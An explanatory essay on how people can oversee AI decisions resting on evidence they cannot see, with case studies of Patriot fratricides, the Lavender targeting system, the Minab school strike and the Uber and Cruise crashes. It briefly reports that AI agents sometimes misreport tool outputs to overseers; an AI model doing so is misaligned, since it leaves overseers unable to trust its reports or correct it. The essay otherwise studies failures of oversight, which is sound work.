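# How people can oversee AI decisions that rest on evidence they cannot see or read

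## What an overseer can and cannot check

In human oversight of AI, a person watches what an AI system does and steps in when it goes wrong. This overseer may be a doctor, an officer, a programmer or a clerk. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk, and many companies promise it voluntarily. Oversight only works if the overseer can tell a good decision from a bad one.

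Suppose an AI system at an insurance company proposes refusing a claim for storm damage to a roof, and a clerk has to click "approve" or "reject". The system has used a drone's thermal readings, 900 pages of policy documents and letters, and a reply from a weather database. The clerk sees only one sentence on the screen, "The damage is older than the storm." That may well be true, but the clerk can't tell from the screen, which would look the same if it were false.

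### Three kinds of unshared evidence

Unshared evidence is everything the system used that the clerk did not see. The clerk cannot access it for three reasons.

Humans cannot see infrared, so the clerk cannot check the thermal readings by eye. Software can turn them into a coloured picture, but then the clerk depends on whoever chose the colour scale, and probably does not know what a rotten rafter looks like in those colours. A surveyor with a moisture meter would solve this problem, and so would testing the system on roofs whose condition surveyors had already established, but more time or a bigger screen would not.

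The clerk can read any page of the letters, but doesn't have time to read all 900 with forty claims waiting. So the system points to the page it relied on, the clerk reads that page, and now and then someone reads a whole file picked at random. The clerk can still miss something important on a page the system did not point to. The problem grows with AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that produce plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than any user can meaningfully review them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and notes that the load compounds with the number of agents.

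The weather database may have returned a single line giving the wind speed on the day. This line is tool output, something a program returned to the AI system during its work. Anyone could check it in seconds, but nobody built a screen that shows it. A fairly easy fix is to store the reply with a record of where it came from (its provenance) and show it to the clerk. The system's own summary of the reply is not enough, because Mitchell and colleagues count misreported tool outputs among the known failures of agents.

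Mixing up these cases wastes effort. Giving the clerk the raw thermal file provides full access but no understanding. Giving the clerk every log of every tool to supply one missing line creates another 900 pages to read. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for oversight, sets three preconditions for successful monitoring. The relevant information must be available, and the overseer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Roughly speaking, the database reply fails on availability, the letters on detection and the thermal file on interpretation.

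### What the overseer is there to do

How much missing evidence matters also depends on the overseer's task. An overseer who approves actions beforehand can delay them while looking for more evidence. One who monitors a running system, ready to interrupt it, may have only seconds. One who grades a system's outputs for training has more time, but developers then adjust the system to earn high grades, so errors the grader misses can recur in decisions the grader never sees. One who reviews a decision afterwards may know the outcome but often cannot undo it.

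The clerk's two buttons are a very limited version of the first task. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, would class them as "trivial monitoring", in which the human can stop the process but cannot otherwise change its result. Their example is a route planner that offers one route, which the driver can only accept or reject. If the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one, they call it endpoint action. If it keeps asking questions (when do you need to arrive, what are you carrying?) and uses the answers to steer the computation, they call it involved interaction. They favour involved interaction because it gives the human more chances to catch a mistake before it becomes an output, although on their analysis it also makes the process harder to predict and explain.

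Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by its results. It is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. They also doubt that one person can do all of it, so their framework has three layers: people who correct single outputs, people who watch for trends across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) starts from the overseer's position instead. An effective overseer needs enough control over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Two contributors to that work, summarizing it in *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), add that this amounts to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If that is right, a well-meaning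 clerk who lacks the facts is neither an effective overseer nor morally responsible for the refusals, even if the clerk signed the letter.

An overseer can fail in two ways. Rubber-stamping is approving a decision without a check that could have led to rejecting it, though the decision is often still correct. Wrongful override is rejecting a correct decision. Organisations tend to question overrides but overlook individual approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends auditing a sample of the approvals and asking overseers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree.

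The harm from wrongly overriding an AI is easy to underrate. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay for general readers, describes a hypothetical hospital system that diagnoses 90% of cases correctly, overseen by doctors who get 80% right. If we assume for simplicity that each case has two possible answers and that a doctor's mistakes are independent of the system's, the two will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 18 of those. A conscientious doctor who overrules the system at every disagreement would therefore lower the hospital's accuracy from 90% to 80%.

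### Automation bias

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control and left a human operator to watch them. One difficulty is that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

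Bainbridge's other difficulty would remain even if the operator's attention never failed. A computer can decide faster than the operator, consider more dimensions and apply more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only ask whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no clear standard for what is acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper suggests making the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

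One result is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of an alarm, instead of looking for evidence oneself. Following bad advice is an error of commission, and failing to act because no alarm sounded is an error of omission. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with a total of 19,774 participants. It also repeats a finding from an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera (2017) that people are more likely to trust a system unduly when it is harder to verify that the system is working correctly. This matters a good deal when an AI's evidence is not shared with its overseers.

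Explanations often did not solve the problem in the studies that Romeo and Conti collected. But Kupfer and colleagues (2023) studied AI dashboards for selecting job candidates and found that people who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Telling people about possible AI errors made them check more, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect.

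The evidence is mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), also in the review, found no general deference to the machine; participants followed its advice selectively, when it matched stereotypes they already held. People also distrust machines, sometimes the same ones they defer to. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual.

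### A thousand proposed actions

It is tempting to treat rubber-stamping as a fault of character. A small calculation suggests that it is often a fault in the job.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful and 980 are good. One reviewer cannot see the evidence but feels obliged to reject something, and so rejects 10% at random. That stops 2 harmful actions and 98 good ones. Another reviewer has some useful evidence and catches 80% of the harmful actions (the sensitivity), while wrongly rejecting 5% of the good ones (a specificity of 95%). This reviewer stops 16 harmful actions and 49 good ones.

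To compare them we need a price. Let a blocked good action cost 1, and let a harmful action that gets through cost *L*. A reviewer who rejects a random share *r* of everything then runs up a total cost of

20(1 − *r*)*L* + 980*r* = 20*L* + *r*(980 − 20*L*).

This is a straight line in *r*, so its lowest point is at one end. The best choice is to approve everything (*r* = 0) if *L* is below 49 and to reject everything if *L* is above 49. At exactly 49, all choices are equally good. Rejecting at random therefore never improves on the better of the two ends.

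| Reviewer | Harmful actions stopped | Good actions blocked | Total cost if *L* = 10 | Total cost if *L* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Rejects 10% at random | 2 | 98 | 278 | 1,898 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 980 | 980 | 980 |
| Has useful evidence | 16 | 49 | 89 | 449 |

An overseer with no informative signal does best by always approving or always rejecting. Where most proposals are good and a missed harm is not ruinous, always approving is better, so rubber-stamping is a rational response to a badly designed job. Urging such a reviewer to be more critical raises *r* above zero and makes things worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models as overseers, sets out the relevant distinction from signal detection theory. *d′* measures how well an overseer separates flawed work from sound work, while the criterion is how much evidence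 of a problem the overseer wants before rejecting. Urging the random reviewer to be more critical shifts the criterion but leaves *d′* at zero.

The informed reviewer also makes mistakes. Of the 65 actions this reviewer rejects, 49 were fine, so about three in four rejections are wrong. The share is this high because harm is rare, and it isn't evidence that the reviewer lacks skill. Review is worthwhile when *L* is between about 3 and 233. Below that range it is better to approve everything, and above it to reject everything. Counting only correct decisions would badly mislead an employer, because approving everything is correct 98% of the time and the skilled reviewer only 94.7%.

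The calculation also assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert throughout. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling study with no human subjects, drops that assumption and finds that sending every action to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending only some. In an invented example, a reviewer who tires while checking 1,000 requests catches 30% of the 20 harmful ones, or 6. If a filter forwards only 200 requests, including 15 of the harmful ones, a fresh reviewer who catches 80% of those stops 12.

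People sometimes approve faulty work even when they could have checked it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 36 programmers used an AI agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The participants could read the code and run their own tests, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They still fixed only 28 of the 71 defects, and in 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found the defect. In earlier interviews by the same team, people said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and the agent's past success. That seems sensible, but their sense of when checking was worthwhile was unreliable.

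An overseer who lacks a signal can look for one in five main places. An explanation can supply it if it is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the decision and does not merely sound plausible. An independent check uses evidence that does not come from the AI system, such as the surveyor's moisture meter or a colleague's opinion formed before seeing the system's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining human and AI judgements made separately improves accuracy. A track record shows how often the system errs on a given type of case. This may be enough to decide whether to approve all cases of that type, but it cannot identify the bad ones. Replay means re-examining a decision from a stored record of what the system received and did, or running the system again on that record. It can recover evidence that nobody saw at the time, if that evidence was stored.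 Outcomes are often the most convincing signal, but they arrive late and mostly for actions the overseer allowed, since the overseer rarely learns what a blocked action would have done.

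## Air-defence and targeting systems

The crew of an air-defence battery may have to decide within a minute whether to fire, too soon for any outcome to help them judge whether the system is right. The best-documented case is the Patriot, a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three aircrew. Since then, armies have begun to use software that combines many kinds of intelligence and proposes targets on the ground.

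When an air-defence or targeting system helps to kill the wrong people, reports often give the cause only as "AI" or "human error". Those labels can hide three different causes. The data may have been false or out of date, the system may have drawn a wrong conclusion from sound data, or the person reviewing the result may have had no time or nothing independent to compare it with. Each cause needs a different remedy. Newer satellite images would not correct a badly written classification rule, and correcting the rule would not give more time to an officer who has 20 seconds per target.

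### How a Tornado became a missile

A Patriot radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. The computer uses a series of echoes to build a track, its estimate of where one object is and how it is moving. The battery can also send the object a coded radio signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies to automatically. The computer compares the track and the IFF result with stored rules for different kinds of threat and shows the crew a symbol.

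On the night of 22 March 2003, the symbol meant "anti-radiation missile", a missile that homes in on a radar and so, in this case, on the crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, attributes the symbol to classification rules based on the object's flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The rules were broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, although the known Iraqi threat would have justified much tighter rules. The Tornado met the criteria as it began its descent towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's crew, who had about one minute to decide, sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired.

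The rule behind the symbol already took the lack of an IFF reply into account, so the silence was not independent confirmation, although it looked like it. The battery's crew also could not tell from the silence whether they were tracking a hostile missile or a friendly jet with a failed transponder. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply. The equipment had passed a check before the engines started, and the airmen did not know about the fault because the cockpit did not warn of every such failure. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used.

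With a wider view of the airspace, the crew might have been able to tell the jet from an anti-radiation missile. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Waiting would probably have worked too, because the computer would have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The board could establish this afterwards partly because it had the jet's data recorder. But a crew that waits to see whether a real anti-radiation missile changes course may not survive, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

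This evidence suggests that the radar tracked a real object, that the rule misclassified it because of its path and its lack of an IFF reply, and that the crew had no good way to discover the error. The American inquiry gave a narrower explanation. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The transponder did fail, but a rule that treats a missing reply as suspicious is only as reliable as the IFF on friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many exercises. The British board seems closer to the truth in listing eight contributory factors, including the classification rules, the crew's training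 and the transponder.

### An order nobody meant as an order to fire

Commanders had tried to add a human check before a Patriot hit the F/A-18 on 2 April. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes the attempt. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby. No missile could launch until somebody switched a launcher to ready, which was supposed to allow a second look.

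Then electromagnetic interference created a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. The director either had not known that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten it in the rush.

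According to Central Command's summary, relayed in a Washington Post story in the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile, and an air-defence headquarters then made the same mistake. This suggests a wrong conclusion about a real aircraft, rather than the false data that Hawley blames. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine exact causes, so the cause of this incident may remain uncertain.

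If Hawley is right, asking a neighbouring Patriot battery would have been a poor check, because the radars were producing the error together. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that these "ghost tracks" appeared when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight. The crews had done what they had learned in training and from their commanders.

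### Eleven engagements

The Patriots' measured reliability depends on what their mistakes are divided by. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If each sortie counts as one chance to make a mistake, which is a crude assumption, two mistakes mean the system correctly cleared 99.995% of friendly flights. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements, and two of them (18%) hit friendly jets. The 18% is the relevant rate for a crew looking at a missile symbol, because nobody asks them to approve the thousands of flights that never produce one.

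The 18% figure also combines two kinds of label. The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of them successes and the ninth a probable success. So the ballistic-missile label was right nine times out of ten, and the anti-radiation label was wrong the only time a crew fired because of it. One case proves little, but *Machine Failing* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that operational testing had already shown that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

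A crew that distrusted every label on the screen would have spared two jets but let nine ballistic missiles through. After the F/A-18 was shot down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This could have let missiles through, because they often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission. Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more came.

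The Defense Science Board wanted the military to repair the identification friend or foe (IFF) system, set up safe return corridors for aircraft and share data better between air-defence systems. It also wanted "more operator involvement and control", supported by new software, displays and training. The senior British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry also recommended an IFF check of every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

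*Machine Failing* is sceptical about relying on the operators. It argues that the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, had settled on an unreliable design years earlier, and that even experienced crews would have had very little time and information with which to overrule it. This seems right about the Tornado, since more control would not have given the Patriot crew any new information, whereas a data link might have. Hawley adds that later training taught operators to question the system's labels, but that the Army did not lengthen the training by much, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

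The problem has persisted with newer equipment. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how the US warship Gettysburg fired two missiles at two friendly jets over the Red Sea within about a minute and hit one of them. The Navy's investigation found that the commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

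In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The investigation, *‘Lavender’* (2024), describes a program that rates almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Lavender learns the features of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looks for the same features in everyone else. People with high ratings became potential targets for bombing, and at the peak there were 37,000 of them.

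About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these people by hand and found that the system was correct in about 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt its results without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the system had picked someone. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, to make sure it was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Permission to bomb still depended on an assessment of how many civilians the strike would kill.

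The check relied on the assumption that the armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. It could not catch wrongly marked men, yet the same officer said that most errors arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his brother or some other man. If Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 were women, removing the women would leave 80 wrongly marked men among 980 people. The error rate would fall from 10% to about 8%.

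The 90% figure applies only to the list from which the staff drew their random sample. Such a sample is a reasonable way to estimate an error rate, and with 300 cases the margin would be only about 3.4 percentage points either way. But the list changed. On days with too few targets, the officer said, the army lowered the rating threshold, and when it defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to list police officers and civil defence workers. The 90% figure may not have held for the people these changes added.

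The Patriot crew had a minute because they thought a missile was coming at them, whereas the 20-second checks were mostly a decision about priorities. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours of work. At an hour each, they would take 37,000 hours, which 100 officers working 12-hour days could finish in about a month. That would have slowed the bombing considerably, and the officers described constant demands for more targets. One of them defended the short checks by saying that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time.

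The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It said the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm case by case.

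Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, because directives can require an examination that hurried people skip. But the denial that any predictive system exists contradicts their account. +972 Magazine challenges that denial by citing footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants and ranks the results. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

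If the officers are right, all three causes contributed: records linked phones to people who no longer carried them, the system mistook some civilians for militants because they communicated like militants, and the reviewers checked almost nothing. The weak review is the best supported of the three because several officers describe it from their own experience. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) also found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

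### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, helps American forces find and choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran. On the first day of the war, 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

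Much of what the public knows about the causes of the strike comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in an internal Pentagon review. Erfan (2026) relays the findings in a strongly partisan newsletter article, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The title mentions only AI, but the article lists flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Newsweek also mentions ignored warnings.

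Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time of the strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, June 2026).

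The Pentagon has published nothing that would settle the matter. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The military delayed a related intelligence review, according to a CNN report cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported pressure from Congress. Newsweek reported that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

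Outdated data is the best-supported cause so far, and it is compatible with Palantir's denial because software can work as designed on an old satellite image. Even a sharp, genuine and correctly interpreted image does not show what has changed on the ground since it was taken. There is no public evidence that Maven drew a wrong conclusion from good data, though outsiders cannot rule it out.

It is plausible that human review was weak, but the evidence comes from press accounts of an unreleased document. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. That average can understate the time spent on each target, because many people may have worked in parallel and may have prepared some targets long before. More time would have helped only if the reviewers had used it to get a newer image or to ask someone who knew the town, since studying the same old image for longer might only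 have made them more confident.

### Whether a human was in control

People often say, as Amodei did, that a human makes the final decision. EconoTimes reports that the retired US general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision at Minab. The Israeli lecturer said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". The US military requires "positive human control" of its automated weapons.

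There is a serious argument for putting a person in the chain. A person can refuse, know things that no sensor has recorded, and answer for the result in a way that software can't. They may also stop a mistake, even if they rarely do.

Hawley, after a career with Patriot, replies that the Pentagon has never clearly defined positive human control, and that in practice the term can mean little more than "a warm body" at the control station. An automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. But operators who controlled the system too tightly could be overwhelmed in an attack by many ballistic missiles at once, so he does not conclude that humans should approve everything.

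One of the Israeli officers said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief, like automation bias, can lead human reviewers into error. But +972 Magazine gives no error rate for human analysts doing the same job, so we can't tell whether Lavender's 90% accuracy was better or worse. If the machine was better, that would be a reason to drop the human signature or give the reviewer other evidence, but hardly a reason to call the signature a safeguard.

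It is more useful to ask what evidence could have made the person refuse than whether a human decided. The officer checking Lavender's targets would have refused on hearing a woman's voice. The crew that shot down the Tornado would have held fire if they had received an IFF reply, which the jet could not send, or seen the jet change course, which they had no time to wait for. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case did not know that he was making the decision.

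Reviewers who ask for more evidence can still get the wrong evidence. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after several of the ship's crew reported that the plane was descending. *Machine Failing* retells one reconstruction, still uncertain, in which the ship's computer gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. In this account, when the crew asked for an update on the old number, they received accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

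The public does not yet know what the person who approved the Minab strike saw, how long that person had to decide, or whether the screen showed the date of the image.

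## Driverless cars and the reconstruction of a crash

When a driverless car hits someone, investigators usually have a stored record of what the system received and did, which the public still lacks for Minab. For example, on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber was driving itself when it struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, later reconstructed the last seconds, largely from the car's own data.

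### How the car worked out what was around it

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and software. A lidar on the roof measured distances in all directions, to more than 100 metres, by timing reflections of laser light. Eight radars did the same with radio waves, alternating between a narrow beam that reached 180 metres and a wide one that reached 65. Eleven cameras helped identify objects and read traffic lights.

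The software combined these readings into one list of objects. It gave each object a position, heading, speed and label (vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other"). It ranked some sensors above others and favoured recent readings over older ones.

The software then predicted each object's path from its past positions and a goal assigned according to its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as standing still.

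The trouble came when the software changed an object's label, because it then stopped using the object's past positions. Suppose a woman is 20 feet to the left of a car's lane and walking towards it at 5 feet a second. From two readings a second apart, the software can predict that she will reach the lane in about four seconds. With only the latest reading, it can place an object 20 feet to the left but has no obvious reason to brake.

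The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted from the woman's movement that she would cross, but only if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian, and it never gave her that label.

### The last six seconds

The car was doing about 44 mph when its radar first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The table combines the software's record with video from a camera facing the operator.

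| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Looking down, since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane | Looking down |
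| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | | Starts to steer |

Even when the software kept a label long enough to build up a history, it predicted the wrong path. It classified the woman as a vehicle, and later as a bicycle, and predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car, but she was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

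The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but, by design, delayed braking for one second. Uber called this "action suppression". The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted the operator when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard, at up to 0.71 g, only if that could still prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown.

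Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. At that rate, stopping from 43 mph takes about 68 feet. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 73 feet from the woman when the software detected the emergency. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might not have stopped in time, but the impact would probably have been far slower than 39 mph.

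Uber used the delay because it feared false alarms, in which the car would brake violently for a hazard that did not exist and could cause a crash. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not link those crashes to false alarms. Uber removed the delay after Tempe and reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

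### What the operator could see

The video from the car's forward-facing cameras is misleading. The woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, shoes first, so someone who saw only the video might conclude that no driver could have avoided her.

Four days later, police reenacted the scene at the same hour, with an officer of similar height in dark clothes holding a bicycle. Another officer, driving the same car at 5 mph, could see her from 637 feet away. NTSB investigators at the scene found the road much better lit than in the video. They also worked out that the operator would have had a clear line of sight to the woman from the moment the radar first detected her.

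An attentive driver might still have noticed her later than the radar did, because the car was coming out of a curve, where drivers rarely look beyond their own lane. The NTSB estimated that such a driver would have had between two and four seconds to see her and start braking. This estimate is cautious because it sets aside 2.1 seconds for stopping but assumes the car keeps moving at full speed during that time.

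So anyone who looked through the windscreen could have seen the important evidence, unlike infrared readings or a stack of 900 pages. But for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, the operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the car's tablet, which was part of her job. The tablet's log contained no such activity, and the streaming provider's records showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

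Replay was most useful here because several records from separate sources contradicted one person's account. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's failings as contributing causes, which help explain why she stopped watching.

Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the operator had completed it 73 times. People become worse at noticing a system's failures as those failures become rarer. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. A camera already pointed at each operator, but Uber rarely reviewed the footage, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched hers before the crash. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the checks it made between April 2017 and February 2018.

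### What the log could not settle

Investigators knew that the "vehicle" at 5.6 seconds was a woman with a bicycle because they had other evidence, including her body, the bicycle and the video. The label alone would have misled them. An object that no sensor detects leaves no entry in the log, so an empty log could mean either that the road was empty or that the sensors missed something.

Uber also supplied the data and the playback. Volvo's control modules had recorded the car's motion separately, and the NTSB confirmed that the two sets of data agreed. But Volvo's modules did not record lidar labels, so the most important columns of the table depend on Uber's records. There is no sign that Uber altered those records, and tampering is less likely because they were damaging to Uber.

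The log shows that the software kept changing its label for the woman, but not why. In one passage, the NTSB says the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a crosswalk. In another, it says the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. The second explanation accounts for the bad prediction but not the bad label.

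Working out what another design would have done is even harder. The Volvo had a factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of how the woman might have walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a woman walking in a straight line at constant speed.

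Uber ran its revised software on the same crash and reported that the new version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Uber's engineers already knew what had gone wrong and a test on one crash can't show how often the new software would brake unnecessarily.

Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran the most convincing test. It used a real Volvo of the same model on a closed course, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Neither Volvo nor Uber ran the test, and the result did not depend on assuming that the sensors worked.

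### Letting the video speak for itself

In Tempe, the investigators obtained the data and drew up their own timeline. After a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the company under review, General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, decided what to show and say about it. According to Luu's summary of the later inquiry, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and put her in the path of a driverless Cruise car. After the impact, the Cruise car moved forward again in a "pullover maneuver" and dragged her 20 feet before stopping.

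The next morning, Cruise employees described the accident by video call to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to the US Department of Justice, their spoken summary left out the dragging, and technical difficulties prevented the part of the video that showed it from playing. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also left out the dragging, although the report had to describe events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the full video the same day, but did not correct the omission, and a further report ten days after the accident still left out the dragging. The legal scholar Smith (2024) notes that Cruise did mention it in its 30-day report.

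NHTSA had the video within a day but no description of what to look for in it. According to Cruise, the video lasted 45 seconds and was divided into nine panes. At other meetings it played in full, but Cruise staff still did not mention the dragging, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess* (2024) adds that two people familiar with the video said the dragging was easy to miss. Cruise showed the journalists who covered the crash an incomplete version.

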